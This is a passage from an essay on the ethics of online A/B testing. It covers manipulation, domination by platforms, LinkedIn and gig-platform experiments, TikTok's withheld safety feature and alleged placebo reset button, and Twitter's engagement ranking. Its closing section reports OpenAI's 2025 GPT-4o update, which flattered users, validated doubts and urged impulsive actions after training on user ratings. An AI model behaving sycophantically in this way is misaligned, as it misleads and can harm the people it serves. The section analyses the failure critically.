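Some influences are much harder to find than a late fee. Deceptive Design's *AI, hypernudging and system-level deceptive patterns* describes how the legal scholars Mark Leiser and Cristiana Santos rank deceptive patterns by visibility, from those an investigator can easily spot to those that take extensive work to detect. A ranking algorithm that exploits a weakness would be towards the hidden end, because each post in the feed can look ordinary.

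### Whether all design manipulates

Every page influences the people who use it. A list has to put something at the top, and a form has to start with an option selected or with none. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who developed the idea of nudging, argue that since designers can't avoid influencing people, they may as well do it for people's benefit. A company could go further and claim that if all design influences users, it makes no sense to call any one design manipulative.

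This doesn't follow, because influences differ in how they work. StubHub had to show its fee somewhere, but it could choose a place that helped people compare prices or one that made comparison harder. For more than a year and a half, it had shown the fee where it helped people compare. Susser and colleagues similarly distinguish nudges that correct people's biases from nudges that exploit them. Many cases will be unclear, such as a slightly larger "buy" button, and Susser and colleagues allow that manipulation may be a matter of degree.

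Companies can also say that advertisers have always used these tactics. Shops announced last-minute sales long before the internet, and mostly we put up with it. Susser and colleagues agree that the tactics are old but deny that all advertising is manipulative. A doctor who advertises on a health website gives useful information to people who want it. But Susser and colleagues would call a psychiatrist's advertisement manipulative if it appeared only to people who seemed depressed, at the times of day when they felt worst. Exploitative advertisements have always existed, but that is a reason to object to them too, not to excuse the websites.

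Dickinson (2024), in *The Patterns of Digital Deception*, doubts that digital tools have any special power to deceive. He argues that they differ from older methods in being cheap and working on a huge scale, so a scheme that once took a skilled con artist hours can now reach one more person at almost no cost. He is writing about online fraud, but the point applies to testing too. A box office could always add a fee at the last moment, but it could not try this on a random half of several million customers and learn within two weeks how much the fee earned. Dickinson concludes that existing law covers such deception. He wants private lawsuits to handle more of the enforcement, while the authorities concentrate on schemes that such lawsuits have trouble reaching. If he is right, critics should claim only that testing makes an old kind of manipulation more efficient, though that is still a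 serious complaint.

### Whether manipulation requires intent

People who manipulate others normally mean to. Jongepier and Klenk recount that the philosopher Marcia Baron finds it strange to imagine someone apologising for manipulating a friend and saying they hadn't realised they were doing it. If manipulation has to be intentional, a company whose tests happen to favour a misleading page has not manipulated anyone. This is a problem for critics who argue that tests find weaknesses without anyone intending it but also rely on Susser and colleagues' definition of manipulation, which covers only intentional influence.

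The two claims are compatible if they apply to different moments. A team may learn by accident that a false timer raises sales, but it releases the timer to everyone deliberately. If it knows by then that the timer works by rushing people, it intends to rush them. Staff often know this. According to Forrester, a consulting firm, Amazon agreed in September 2025 to pay $2.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over designs that allegedly manipulated millions of people into paying for subscriptions and made it hard to cancel. Amazon's employees had pointed out the problem.

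The intention is harder to find when nobody looks at the winning version, as when software writes the variants, runs the tests and releases whichever does best. In Jongepier and Klenk's collection, Massimiliano Cappuccio, Constantine Sandis and Austin Wyatt argue that manipulation through the pursuit of engagement emerges from the whole system, and that no individual's intentions explain it. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes looking at influence that is not accidental, whether or not anyone intends it. The winner of an A/B test fits that description well. The timer is on the page because it changed what people did, even if nobody at the company has thought about how.

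Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, separates manipulating from being manipulated. He argues that people have been manipulated if an injustice explains, in the right way, what they did or believed, and that a machine without intentions can cause this. A shopper who buys in a hurry because of a false deadline would have been manipulated even if a program invented the deadline. The drawback is that we must know that a design is unjust before we can tell whether it manipulates people, so critics can't cite manipulation to show that a design is unjust.

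The timer misleads shoppers whether or not anyone intended it to, so intent matters more for deciding whom to blame than for deciding whether to remove it. Even a fully automated company has people who chose the metric and decided that nobody needed to check the winning versions. They could have asked a sample of buyers whether they believed the deadline, or what total they expected to pay. If they never asked, they can truthfully say they didn't intend to mislead anyone, but they are still responsible for failing to find out.

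## The view that the wrong lies in unaccountable power

Some critics object mainly to a company's power to decide alone what millions of people see, pay or earn. The company can change people's circumstances whenever it likes and learn from how they react, and those people can't hold anyone there accountable. It would still have this power even if it asked permission for its risky tests and checked every winning version for manipulation.

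### Freedom as non-domination

The philosophical version of this view comes from republicanism, a tradition in political thought unrelated to the US party. The historian Quentin Skinner and the philosopher Philip Pettit think that a slave whose kind master never interferes is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any moment. They are objecting to the more familiar liberal idea, which the philosopher Isaiah Berlin defended in 1958, that people are free to the extent that nobody interferes with them. As Prospect's *Just Freedom* recounts, Pettit also uses the example of Nora, from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, whose husband, Torvald, denies her nothing but still has power over her.

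Pettit calls this domination. Hans de Zwart, of the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, explains the idea in *Freedom From Domination and Our Technological Predicament*. One party dominates another if it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Power is arbitrary, roughly, if nothing forces its holder to follow the interests of the people it affects, as those people see them. Someone can also interfere without dominating. If you ask a friend to keep the key to your drinks cabinet and return it only at a day's notice, she restricts what you can do tonight, but on your terms.

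De Zwart gave up Google's services in 2014. His maps were worse and he had trouble finding old emails, yet he felt freer. Berlin's account can't easily explain this, since Google had not stopped him from doing anything. On the republican account, he had escaped a company that could withdraw its services whenever it chose.

The republican account also covers people who don't know that anyone has power over them. De Zwart borrows an example from Andrew Roberts, in which someone secretly takes embarrassing information from a diary and passes it on. If the diarist never finds out, a liberal has trouble explaining how she has lost any freedom, but a republican can say that others now have power over her that she doesn't control. Similarly, a platform can dominate users who don't know that it runs tests.

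Other theorists worry about citizens as much as customers. Aytac (2022) argues in *Digital Domination* that social media companies can arbitrarily interfere with people's political choices because these companies partly set the terms of public debate. *Digital Domination* (2025), a different article with the same main title, concludes that people are truly free only if they can hold algorithms and their developers to account.

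### What experiments add to a company's power

The scholar Shoshana Zuboff, whose work de Zwart draws on, calls the business model that Google pioneered "surveillance capitalism". Companies collect as much data as they can, use it to predict what people will do, and sell the predictions, mostly to advertisers. Zuboff considers constant experimentation part of this model because correlations don't show how to change behaviour. For example, people who open an app in the morning may stay longer, but a company has to run a test to learn whether a morning notification would make other people stay longer.

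Zuboff also argues that earlier companies depended on the public in ways that Google does not, since its paying customers are advertisers. In a passage that de Zwart quotes, she says these companies have taken rights for themselves by "unilateral declaration", and calls the result an "automated coup from above". This exaggerates, because companies must still obey courts, and advertisers will pay only while people keep using their services. But she is right that a platform writes its own terms of service, which users can only accept or reject, and then tests whatever it thinks those terms permit.

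De Zwart's best example is an experiment during the 2010 US congressional elections, in which Facebook showed messages about voting to 61 million users. The researchers estimated that the messages directly led 60,000 more people to vote, and that another 280,000 voted because of the messages' effect on their friends, together about 0.6% of the number who saw them. The result suggests that Facebook could affect a close election by sending such messages only to some districts, even though encouraging people to vote seems harmless. De Zwart observes that experiments like this one show far more potential for interference than actual interference. He goes too far in inferring from the emotion study that Facebook can manipulate emotions at will, since that study found only tiny changes in what people wrote.

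### Harmless tests and tests without consent

Suppose a website for freelancers tries a new ranking formula on a random half of them, and nobody loses work. The formula misleads no one, and an ethics board might have waived consent because the risk was low. A republican critic can still object that the site could just as easily have introduced a formula that ruined people, and that only its own restraint stopped it.

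Now suppose the freelancers own the site. They elect a committee, which approves the same test, publishes the result and hears appeals from anyone whose income falls. Individual freelancers haven't consented to the test, and some may have voted against everyone on the committee. A strict defender of consent therefore can't accept the test, but the republican critic can, because the site can't simply ignore the freelancers' interests.

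Consent may also do little to reduce domination. According to *The Disempowering Effects of Experimentation on Humans* (Weiss, 2024), gig workers, who find short-term jobs through an app or website, waive their rights when they open an account. People who need the work would probably sign even a more detailed form.

Pettit's definition concerns power over people's choices, so the view need not condemn every test by a powerful company. A test of button colours, for example, hardly affects any choice that matters. The objection to unaccountable power is much stronger when a test affects someone's livelihood.

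### LinkedIn's tests of contact recommendations

LinkedIn, a professional network owned by Microsoft, suggests new contacts through a feature called People You May Know. In 2015 and 2019, it randomly assigned users to different versions of the feature's algorithm. Some versions led people to form more "weak ties" (connections to people with whom they shared few contacts), and others led them to form fewer. The first round included more than 4 million people and the second more than 16 million. LinkedIn did not notify them, according to UPI (2022). The figure of 20 million people in news reports of a five-year experiment combines the two rounds, and doesn't mean that each person was in a test for five years.

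The company designed the tests to improve its suggestions. After the first round, researchers at LinkedIn and MIT realised that they could use the data to examine a well-known sociological theory that acquaintances are more useful than close friends for finding work because they hear about different jobs. Earlier studies of social networks had found the opposite, but they had only observed people's existing contacts, and job seekers may choose their contacts differently from other people. The researchers avoided this problem by using only the differences in people's networks that the random assignment had caused.

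The researchers counted a connection as leading to a job if a user joined the contact's company at least a year after the contact did, and at least a year after the two connected. The chance of this rose with the number of contacts the two shared, up to about ten, and then fell. When the researchers measured closeness by how often people exchanged messages, the weakest ties were the most useful. Weak ties also led to more job applications in digital industries, while strong ties did better in industries that relied less on software.

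According to Natasha Singer's New York Times report, reprinted by the NZ Herald, users who received more suggestions of moderately weak ties were twice as likely to get jobs at those contacts' companies as users who received more suggestions of strong ties. The chance that any one connection would lead to a job was well under 1%, so doubling it made little difference to most people. But users in the second round started 600,000 new jobs, so small differences in probability could affect many people's careers.

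LinkedIn told Singer that it had followed its user agreement and privacy policy, and had used "noninvasive" methods "without any experimentation on members". The last claim is hard to believe, since the researchers called these people "experimental subjects". Karthik Rajkumar, a LinkedIn scientist who worked on the study, said, "No one was put at a disadvantage to find a job." Sinan Aral of MIT, the lead author, said the aim was to learn from the tests and then give everyone a better algorithm. By the time of Singer's report, LinkedIn had used the findings in other features, including one that tells members when a contact is hiring, but had made no changes to People You May Know based on the study.

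LinkedIn's tests do not look manipulative, because users could judge each suggested contact for themselves, ignore the suggestions and look for other people. Having these options also limited LinkedIn's power over them, though few people would think to search for a useful stranger the algorithm had never shown them.

The argument that LinkedIn dominated its members rests more on who could question the company. LinkedIn's rules barred outside researchers from testing its members, but LinkedIn did not say in those rules or in its privacy policy that it might do so itself. MIT's ethics board approved the study, but LinkedIn had finished the first round of tests before anyone thought of it as a study. When Singer asked how LinkedIn had considered the long-term effects on people's employment, the company did not answer directly, and members had no better way to get an answer.

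### Experiments on freelancers

The freelancers in *The Experimental Hand* (Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran, 2023) had more to lose. The study uses qualitative data collected over time from one of the world's largest online labour platforms. It covers more than a decade of the platform's operation, according to Weiss's summary for Imperial College London.

At first the platform told workers about its experiments and let them choose whether to join. It then began assigning them to treatment and control groups without telling them. Later, it constantly tested many features at once, again in secret. According to Weiss, such platforms experimented with how they scored people's work, how they listed skills on profiles and how workers could communicate with the people who hired them. These changes affected ratings and the amount of work people received.

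After the platform stopped announcing its experiments, workers noticed them mainly because things kept changing. Weiss reports that chatbots blocked their messages when they tried to complain or opt out. He compares their situation to finding, every time you walk into your office, that someone has redesigned it and changed the rules for judging your work and talking to your boss.

Rahman and colleagues found that workers' autonomy, or control over their own work, increased during the open experiments and decreased once the platform concealed them. Workers eventually saw their reduced autonomy as "business as usual". Weiss describes frustration turning into apathy, and workers who felt that the platform treated them as lab rats. A company that only counted complaints could therefore mistake resignation for approval.

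Weiss also says that workers' income and well-being declined. The study is better evidence of how workers understood the changes than of what caused such a decline. The platform may have changed in many other ways over the decade, and there was no similar platform with open experiments for comparison. The concealed tests also became more frequent, so it is hard to separate the effects of secrecy and constant change. But the rise in autonomy during the first period suggests that workers did not object to experiments as such.

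*The Invisible Cage* (Rahman, 2021) found that when a platform rated freelancers by criteria they couldn't predict, some tried out ways to raise their scores, while others limited what they did on the platform. Their reactions depended partly on how much they relied on the platform for work and whether their scores had recently fallen.

### Testing or market power?

A labour platform could change its rating formula overnight and cost people their income without ever running a test. Tech Policy Press' *The Game Behind the Gig Economy* describes how Uber offers drivers their next fare before the current ride is over, and how Lyft has offered bonuses of more than $100 to drivers who haven't logged in for a while. The companies don't disclose the algorithms behind such offers. A driver may reasonably resent this whether or not A/B testing was involved.

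The view is therefore mainly an objection to power that people can't check or easily escape. Testing adds to this power by showing the company what works on people. It can also make resisting together harder, because a test is less noticeable than a change for everyone. If a platform gives a new formula to a random tenth of its freelancers, a woman who then gets fewer invitations may think that clients have lost interest in her.

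Because the view focuses on dependence, it applies less to companies that people can easily leave. OkCupid's false match scores would have been wrong even if there had been many equally good dating sites, and deception and lack of consent explain that wrong much better than domination does.

Some philosophers also doubt that power makes people unfree if its holder is very unlikely to use it. De Zwart recounts Matthew Kramer's example of a giant who could easily rule his neighbours but hates the idea and goes to live alone in a cave. Kramer thinks the neighbours are as free as before. Pettit replies that they have less to fear but are still in the giant's power. The disagreement matters for Facebook's potential influence on elections, since Facebook may never try to swing one. It matters less for the labour platform, which constantly changed people's working conditions.

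### Leaving, having a say and outside oversight

People who can easily leave a platform are less subject to its power. But users can't leave in protest at a test they know nothing about, and leaving may be hard. De Zwart once waited alone at a gym because his teammates had cancelled a basketball game on WhatsApp, which he hadn't checked. Freelancers who leave a labour platform may lose their ratings and regular clients. Weiss warns platforms that secret tests are especially risky where users can switch easily. That is a good commercial reason to be open, but it is weakest where workers most need protection, because a platform risks little by annoying workers who can't easily leave.

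Workers could also have a say in which tests go ahead. Weiss proposes that companies set up internal bodies where users, managers and designers negotiate over experiments. In *The App Is the Boss and It's Deepening Inequality in New York*, the advocacy site Inequality.org calls for worker representation and a right to appeal decisions before anyone loses their income. *Opaque Algorithms Are Creating an Invisible Cage for Platform Workers* (Rahman, 2021) points to cooperatives, in which workers control the platform.

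Representation would meet much of the objection if the company had to act on what workers decided. But workers have different interests. Established freelancers with high ratings might block a test of a formula that helps newcomers, and the newcomers would then be subject to the unchecked power of their colleagues instead of the company. Pettit faces a similar problem with democratic states. His solution includes dividing power between several bodies and making the law hard for a majority to change. A platform could likewise let workers' representatives approve tests but give individual workers a right of appeal to someone independent.

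Outside oversight could help on a network like LinkedIn, where millions of members can't negotiate over each test. Weiss cites Microsoft's internal ethics and compliance boards as a precedent, but a board that management can overrule leaves the company's power intact. Straub doubts that the ethical framework Weiss calls for would be enough on its own. The board that Grimmelmann and Henry proposed comes closer to what republicans want, because management couldn't overrule it. It would still need to let users bring complaints, or it would protect them only from the problems board members happened to notice.

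## Whether leaving people in a control group can wrong them

When a company runs an A/B test of a safety feature, the control group may have more to complain about than the treatment group, because its members go without the feature while the test runs. People who object to A/B tests usually worry about the treatment group, whose members get something untried. TikTok tested a safety feature this way on millions of Americans, and New York State accuses it of running another test in which people turned on a safety tool that did nothing.

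### The backtest

TikTok's main screen, the For You feed, shows videos that an algorithm predicts each person will watch. Someone who lingers on sad videos may get more and more of them. In December 2021 TikTok announced, in *An update on our work to safeguard and diversify recommendations*, that it was testing ways to interrupt runs of similar videos on subjects such as sadness, breakups and extreme dieting. It said these videos might be fine one at a time but "problematic if viewed in clusters".

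The post didn't mention that some users would go without the change. According to Bloomberg Businessweek's *TikTok Withheld a Safety Feature From Millions* (Carville, 2026), TikTok had given the new algorithm to 90% of its US users by early 2022 and kept the other 10% on the old one as a control group, which the magazine estimates contained about 15 million people. Testing a change this way, when most users already have it, is called backtesting.

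Bloomberg's account relies on a 14-page document, now under court seal, that TikTok's safety and algorithm teams wrote in March 2023. The magazine had asked TikTok about Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from New York who died by suicide in February 2022, and the teams reviewed what his account had shown him. They found that the test had randomly selected the account on 25 January 2022, so the protections "did not take effect on this user by design". Of 7,563 videos from his last two weeks, 73% were on themes such as mental health struggles, suicide awareness and breakups but did not break TikTok's rules, and almost 10% broke the rules.

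These findings don't show that the test caused his death. Nobody knows what his feed would have contained with the new algorithm, or whether it would have made a difference. But a company can wrong people by exposing them to a risk without good reason, even if they come to no harm. The ethical question therefore doesn't depend on what caused this death.

The teams called the decision "a delicate balance" between keeping users safe and measuring how the change affected the number of daily active users and other main metrics. They recommended shrinking the control group to less than 1% of users and keeping the same people in it for seven days, instead of six months or a year. According to a warning added to the document, a group of the smaller size had still left out at least 1.8 million US users.

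TikTok told Bloomberg in August 2026 that this was a routine test of whether its safety changes were working as intended. It said it had since refined such tests but didn't explain how. A single test can measure both safety and use, so the company's statement and the document may both be accurate.

### The alleged placebo tests

In March 2023 TikTok announced a tool for people who were tired of their recommendations. Social Media Today quoted the company's promise that users would see the feed "as if they just signed up for TikTok".

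New York alleges that TikTok gave thousands of people who turned on this tool, including teenagers and children, a version that left their feeds unchanged, and that these users believed the tool was working (Novak Jones, 2026, *TikTok gave teens, children placebo safety feature in experiment, New York alleges*). TikTok allegedly compared them with people who had the real tool to see how long each group stayed on the app and how advertising revenue changed.

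According to the lawsuit, a product manager for digital well-being objected in an internal chat that the feature was about transparency and control, and wrote, "A placebo group completely conflicts with that." The state says TikTok ran the tests repeatedly during 2023.

New York also alleges that even the working tool reset recommendations only temporarily, although TikTok had told users otherwise. An expert quoted by the Mozilla Foundation had pointed out that the tool doesn't delete any of the data TikTok holds about a user. This makes the allegation more plausible but doesn't show how long a reset lasted.

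### How the tests became public

TikTok had an early opportunity to disclose the backtest in May 2023, two months after its staff wrote the document, when it sent written answers to a committee of the US House of Representatives (TikTok, 2023). The committee had asked for all cases in which A/B tests of the algorithm had harmed users. According to Bloomberg Businessweek, TikTok replied that safety was of the utmost importance and that its content rules also applied during A/B tests. It did not mention the backtest. It also said, in another answer, that it did not believe that using the platform had caused anyone's suicide.

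Two weeks after Bloomberg published its report on 4 August 2026, US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) wrote to TikTok's chief executives. They accepted that companies commonly test whether a feature works, but called it "depraved" to withhold this one from millions of people, and objected that TikTok seemed fixated on engagement. They asked 13 questions, with answers due by 1 September, including what evidence of harm TikTok had before the test, whether it had assessed the risks to minors, and what the test found. Carville (2026) reported in *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment* that TikTok didn't respond to a request for comment on the letter. The senators also cited the case in support of their Kids Online Safety Act. In *Senators press TikTok over withholding of safety features for some users*, Reddick (2026) thought the bill was unlikely to pass in the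 current session.

In September TikTok settled a separate child-safety case with Alabama for up to $300 million, though more than half of that depends on other states settling too (Keller, 2026, *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*). New York's case continued, and the state's claims about both sets of tests became public on 7 October. The state alleges that TikTok made the app "less safe by design" for people in the backtest's control group.

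TikTok has responded differently to the two sets of claims. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) describes a court filing in which the company confirmed that in some tests, part of its traffic "continued to receive the original experience". TikTok denied that this made the app less safe for those users. When Novak Jones reported the placebo allegations, the company said only that it regularly tests new features, as most companies do. It has broadly denied New York's case.

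Nasca's parents sued TikTok in 2023. TikTok invoked Section 230, the US law that protects websites from liability for what users post, and a judge dismissed the case in 2025. The parents' appeal is pending. In a different lawsuit, Arkansas asked to question Nasca's father and show him the document about his son. TikTok objected, and the judge agreed with the company (Bloomberg Businessweek).

### Keeping what everyone had before

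TikTok's best defence is that the control group got the algorithm everyone had the year before. Every staged release makes some people wait, and if TikTok had never built the safeguard, 150 million people would have gone without it instead of 15 million. A critic who objects only when the 15 million go without it may be under the A/B illusion.

A lawsuit filed in Delaware in July 2026 compares such tests to relaxing the seatbelt standards in a child's car seat to see whether more people will buy the seat. The comparison is unfair to TikTok if the control group kept the old algorithm. In that case, a closer comparison is a manufacturer that designs a better belt, fits it to nine seats in ten, and leaves the old belt on the rest to find out whether the new one hurts sales.

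Even so, it can be wrong to help most people and leave out the rest. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines that two children are about to be crushed, and that you can save one or both of them by sacrificing your arms. You may refuse to make that sacrifice. But if you make it, you must save both children, because saving the second requires no further sacrifice. TikTok had already built its safeguard, and extending it to the last 10% of users would have meant giving up little more than the measurement and perhaps some engagement. The company therefore needs to show that the measurement was worth leaving those people out, and it can't do this by pointing out that it could have chosen to protect nobody.

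Staged releases are easier to justify than backtests, because most users wait in case the new feature has faults. In a backtest, the control group waits only so that the company can measure the feature's effect.

It's also unclear whether the people in TikTok's control group kept the old algorithm or lost the new one. Nasca's account entered the test in late January, after TikTok had started testing and releasing the change. If the account already had the safeguard by then, the test took it away, and TikTok can't defend the test by saying that he kept what everyone had before.

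The seven-day tests that TikTok's staff recommended would have raised this problem every week, because most of the people entering a new control group would have had the safeguard the week before. If TikTok drew a new 1% of users at random each week, about 41% of users would spend at least one week in the control group during a year (1 − 0.99⁵²). Still, the shorter tests would be a large improvement, because only a tenth as many people would be unprotected at any time, and someone being shown a run of harmful videos would usually get the safeguard within days.

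### What TikTok already believed

Doctors have a similar problem when they give some patients in a trial an older drug or a placebo. Many rely on the principle of clinical equipoise, which the bioethicist Benjamin Freedman set out in 1987. It permits a trial if medical experts honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor may favour one treatment, as long as she recognises that well-informed colleagues favour the other. The trial should be able to settle the disagreement, and once it does, doctors should stop giving people the worse treatment.

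TikTok had several reasons to think the new algorithm safer. In its December 2021 post, the company warned that watching certain videos one after another could have a negative effect, and said that experts in medicine and clinical psychology were informing its work. Senators had raised the danger of such "rabbit holes" with the company that October. The Wall Street Journal had also tested the app with more than 100 automated accounts. Within about 36 minutes, sad videos made up 93% of the feed of one account programmed to engage with posts about depression, though few people respond to videos as consistently as a program does.

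Still, the safeguard might have changed the order of videos without making anyone feel better. It might even have removed something useful, since the videos in Nasca's feed included testimonials from people who had survived suicide attempts, and a person in distress might find some of these comforting.

This kind of doubt could justify a short test of whether the safeguard helped. But doubt about how well the safeguard worked gave little reason to think the old algorithm was better for users, and TikTok had judged the new one good enough for 90% of them. Uncertainty about daily active users can't establish equipoise, because it concerns what is better for TikTok.

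TikTok could reply that it isn't anyone's doctor. Even in medicine, the bioethicists Franklin Miller and Howard Brody have argued that requiring equipoise wrongly applies the duties of treatment to research. In their view, researchers may give people an inferior option if the knowledge is valuable enough and the risks are reasonable and no greater than necessary. This standard suits platforms better, since they don't promise each user the best possible feed. It also makes a test's size and length central, because a test that is larger or longer than necessary exposes people to needless risk.

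### How many people the test needed

The number of people a test needs depends on what the company wants to measure. Suppose half of all users open the app on a given day. A control group of 500,000, as in the earlier backtest example, would be enough to detect a change of 0.2 percentage points. With 15 million, TikTok could detect a change of about 0.04 points, or roughly 60,000 daily users out of 150 million.

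Now suppose the company wants to know whether the safeguard breaks up runs of harmful videos. If 2% of people on the old algorithm have such a run in a given week, and the new algorithm lowers this to 1.5%, a control group of about 6,300 people would be enough to detect the difference. These percentages are invented, but a safeguard worth having should change what people see by far more than it changes whether they open the app. A control group of 15 million is much easier to explain if the company wanted to measure small changes in use.

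Companies can have decent reasons to measure how a safeguard affects use. A safeguard that makes the app dull could drive people to a rival with no safeguards, and a company may be more willing to keep protections if it knows they barely reduce use. But for these purposes a large loss of users would matter much more than a tiny one, and a small control group could detect a large loss.

The choice of metric also affects what happens after the test. People on the new algorithm may open the app less often because they are bored, or because they no longer see a run of videos that was keeping them up at night, and a count of daily active users doesn't show which. A company that intends to keep the safeguard whatever the result imposes a smaller wrong than one that would drop it to recover the lost visits. The senators asked TikTok whether it had ever declined to introduce a safety feature because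 it reduced visits.

### When to stop a test

Doctors may not know whether a treatment works when a trial starts, but find out before it ends. Large medical trials therefore often have an independent committee that reviews the results during the trial and can recommend stopping it. A 1986 trial compared AZT, the first effective drug against AIDS, with a placebo. When researchers stopped the trial early, 19 of the 137 patients on the placebo had died, compared with one of the 145 on AZT. The researchers then offered the drug to the placebo group.

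A committee that stops a trial at the first sign of a difference risks mistaking luck for a real effect. If it checks the data five times and accepts a 5% risk of that mistake each time, its overall risk is about 14%. Many trials therefore require much stronger evidence for stopping early, such as a difference that chance would produce less than once in a thousand times. Committees often accept weaker evidence when a treatment seems to be hurting people, because a false alarm then does less harm than continuing.

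With 15 million people in a control group, the gap between 2% and 1.5% in the invented example would be more than a hundred times the standard error, so the company could stop after a week even under a very strict rule. Fewer harmful runs don't prove that people are better off, and the benefit may fade as the algorithm adapts. Both are good reasons to keep studying the safeguard, but a much smaller control group would be enough for that.

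Trials may also have rules for individual patients, so that someone on a placebo who gets much worse can often leave the trial and receive treatment. TikTok could have done something similar, because the system that recommends videos also records what each account watches. If videos about self-harm began to fill the feed of someone in the control group, the software could have turned on the safeguard for that person. Analysts could still count the person in the original group, which would make the measured effect of the safeguard a little too small. That error seems acceptable if it avoids knowingly leaving someone without help.

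### Who was in the control group

A former trust and safety team leader at TikTok, who had not known about the backtest, told Bloomberg Businessweek that such tests are common in the industry. But he thought this one's control group was far too large, and that TikTok should have left out minors and dangerous content such as videos about suicide.

The usual worry about releasing versions untested on teenagers is weaker here, because teenagers outside the control group would have received the safeguard at once. TikTok would have lost a direct comparison for the age group it most needed to understand, but it could have compared teenagers' feeds before and after the change. It could also have applied the safeguard to content about suicide and self-harm for everyone and tested it only on milder subjects, such as breakups or fitness.

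Choosing a control group at random doesn't make it fair to leave those people out. A hospital with ten doses of a medicine and twenty equally sick patients might reasonably hold a lottery, since it can't treat everyone. TikTok had no such shortage, because it could have given its safeguard to every user. A lottery would be easier to defend if users had accepted it beforehand, but TikTok didn't ask them. An adult might agree to a 1% chance of a week without a new safeguard if the test would lead to better safeguards for everyone. Fewer would agree to a 10% chance of a year without it so that TikTok could measure its daily traffic more precisely.

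### A button that does nothing

If New York's allegations are true, the placebo tests wronged people in a way that the backtest did not. A person who turned on the reset tool had noticed a problem with her feed and tried to fix it, and she then falsely believed that she had reset her recommendations. Someone in the backtest may never have heard of the safeguard, and had no particular false belief about it.

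That belief could also stop her from trying anything else. If she knew the tool was unavailable, she could tap "Not interested" on the videos, use the app less or delete it. Because she thinks she has already reset her feed, she may wait for it to improve instead. If it doesn't, she may decide that resetting is useless, or that the videos keep coming because of something about her. Unlike OkCupid's false match scores, which misled people about each other, a dead button misleads people about whether their own action worked, and so about what they still need to do.

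Unlike users shown a button that does nothing, patients in a medical placebo trial usually know that they may get a pill with no active ingredient, and agree to take part on that basis. Doctors use placebos because believing in a treatment can itself make people feel better, and the comparison separates this effect from that of the drug. A company could give a similar reason for testing the button, since pressing it might make people pay more attention to their feeds or feel more in control. But that reason wouldn't excuse running the test without users' consent.

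Companies also have a statistical incentive to use placebos, which let them study only the people who turn the tool on. The obvious honest alternative is to offer the tool to one group of users and not to another. But if only 2% of people offered the tool turn it on, and it affects nobody else, the average difference between the groups is a fiftieth of the effect on those who use it. Each group would therefore have to be about 2,500 times (50 squared) as large as in a test limited to people who turn the tool on.

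A company could get nearly the same comparison without lying by showing everyone the button, resetting half of the feeds immediately, and telling the other half that theirs would reset in a week. Some of the people who had to wait would be annoyed and might use the app differently, which would distort the result a little. But they would know that nothing had changed yet, and anyone who couldn't bear another week of the same videos could look for another way to avoid them.

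## Whether engagement tests work against users

Companies often treat engagement as a rough measure of what users want, since people can close an app they dislike. If that is right, most changes that increase engagement in tests are good for users, and conflicts like the one between safety and daily visits at TikTok are exceptions. To check this, researchers have to compare what people engage with to what they would choose on reflection. How much a winning version changes people's opinions or behaviour is a separate question, since people can enjoy a feed that influences them or be annoyed by one that doesn't.

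### What Twitter users said they wanted

Twitter's A/B tests showed that people spent more time on the site when an algorithm ranked their feed than when they saw the newest tweets first. The algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, such as reposting it or lingering on it for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), Milli, Carroll and colleagues asked users whether they wanted the tweets the algorithm picked.

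The researchers recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each participant and covered the page so that participants couldn't read them yet. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each participant followed. Participants then read both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one when they used Twitter.

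The table shows how the algorithm's choices differed from the newest tweets, in standard deviations, a measure of how much the ratings vary. If ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of −0.18 would mean that a random tweet from the algorithm would be rated higher than a random one from the newest tweets about 45% of the time.

| Rating in Milli and colleagues | All tweets | Political tweets |
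|---|---|---|
| Reader wanted to see such tweets | +0.06 | −0.18 |
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |

Users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets. Its choices were also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, and made readers feel worse about those opponents. The researchers had expected the algorithm's choices to make people happier and less angry. They reasoned that platforms test for what brings people back, and that good moods bring people back. Readers did feel a little happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious.

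The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more often Democrats, and they rated every tweet, whereas people normally scroll past many. Still, a feed of the newest posts is a low standard, and a ranking system that learns from people's behaviour but improves on it by only 0.06 standard deviations does little to find what users say they want.

Milli and colleagues also tried ranking each person's roughly twenty tweets by that person's own answers. The resulting feed was less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, mostly because it had fewer tweets from the reader's political opponents and less hostility towards the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. Breaking ties in favour of tweets without that hostility greatly reduced it, without giving readers more tweets from their own side.

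An answer someone gives seconds after reading a tweet may therefore differ from their considered preference. A person might say no to every tweet from the other party and still think, on reflection, that she ought to hear from it sometimes. Asking users is better than counting their clicks, at least for politics, but it can introduce its own biases.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong.

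During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the influence of the main score, which had been limiting flattery.

The company then gave the model to a small number of users in an A/B test. It measured thumbs up and down, which of two side-by-side answers people preferred, and patterns of use. These users seemed to like the model. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt "slightly off", but none had specifically flagged flattery, and OpenAI had no formal test for it before release. The company chose to go with the users' reactions over the testers' impressions.

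OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. The problem was clear by Sunday, and on Monday the company began moving everyone back to the earlier version. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

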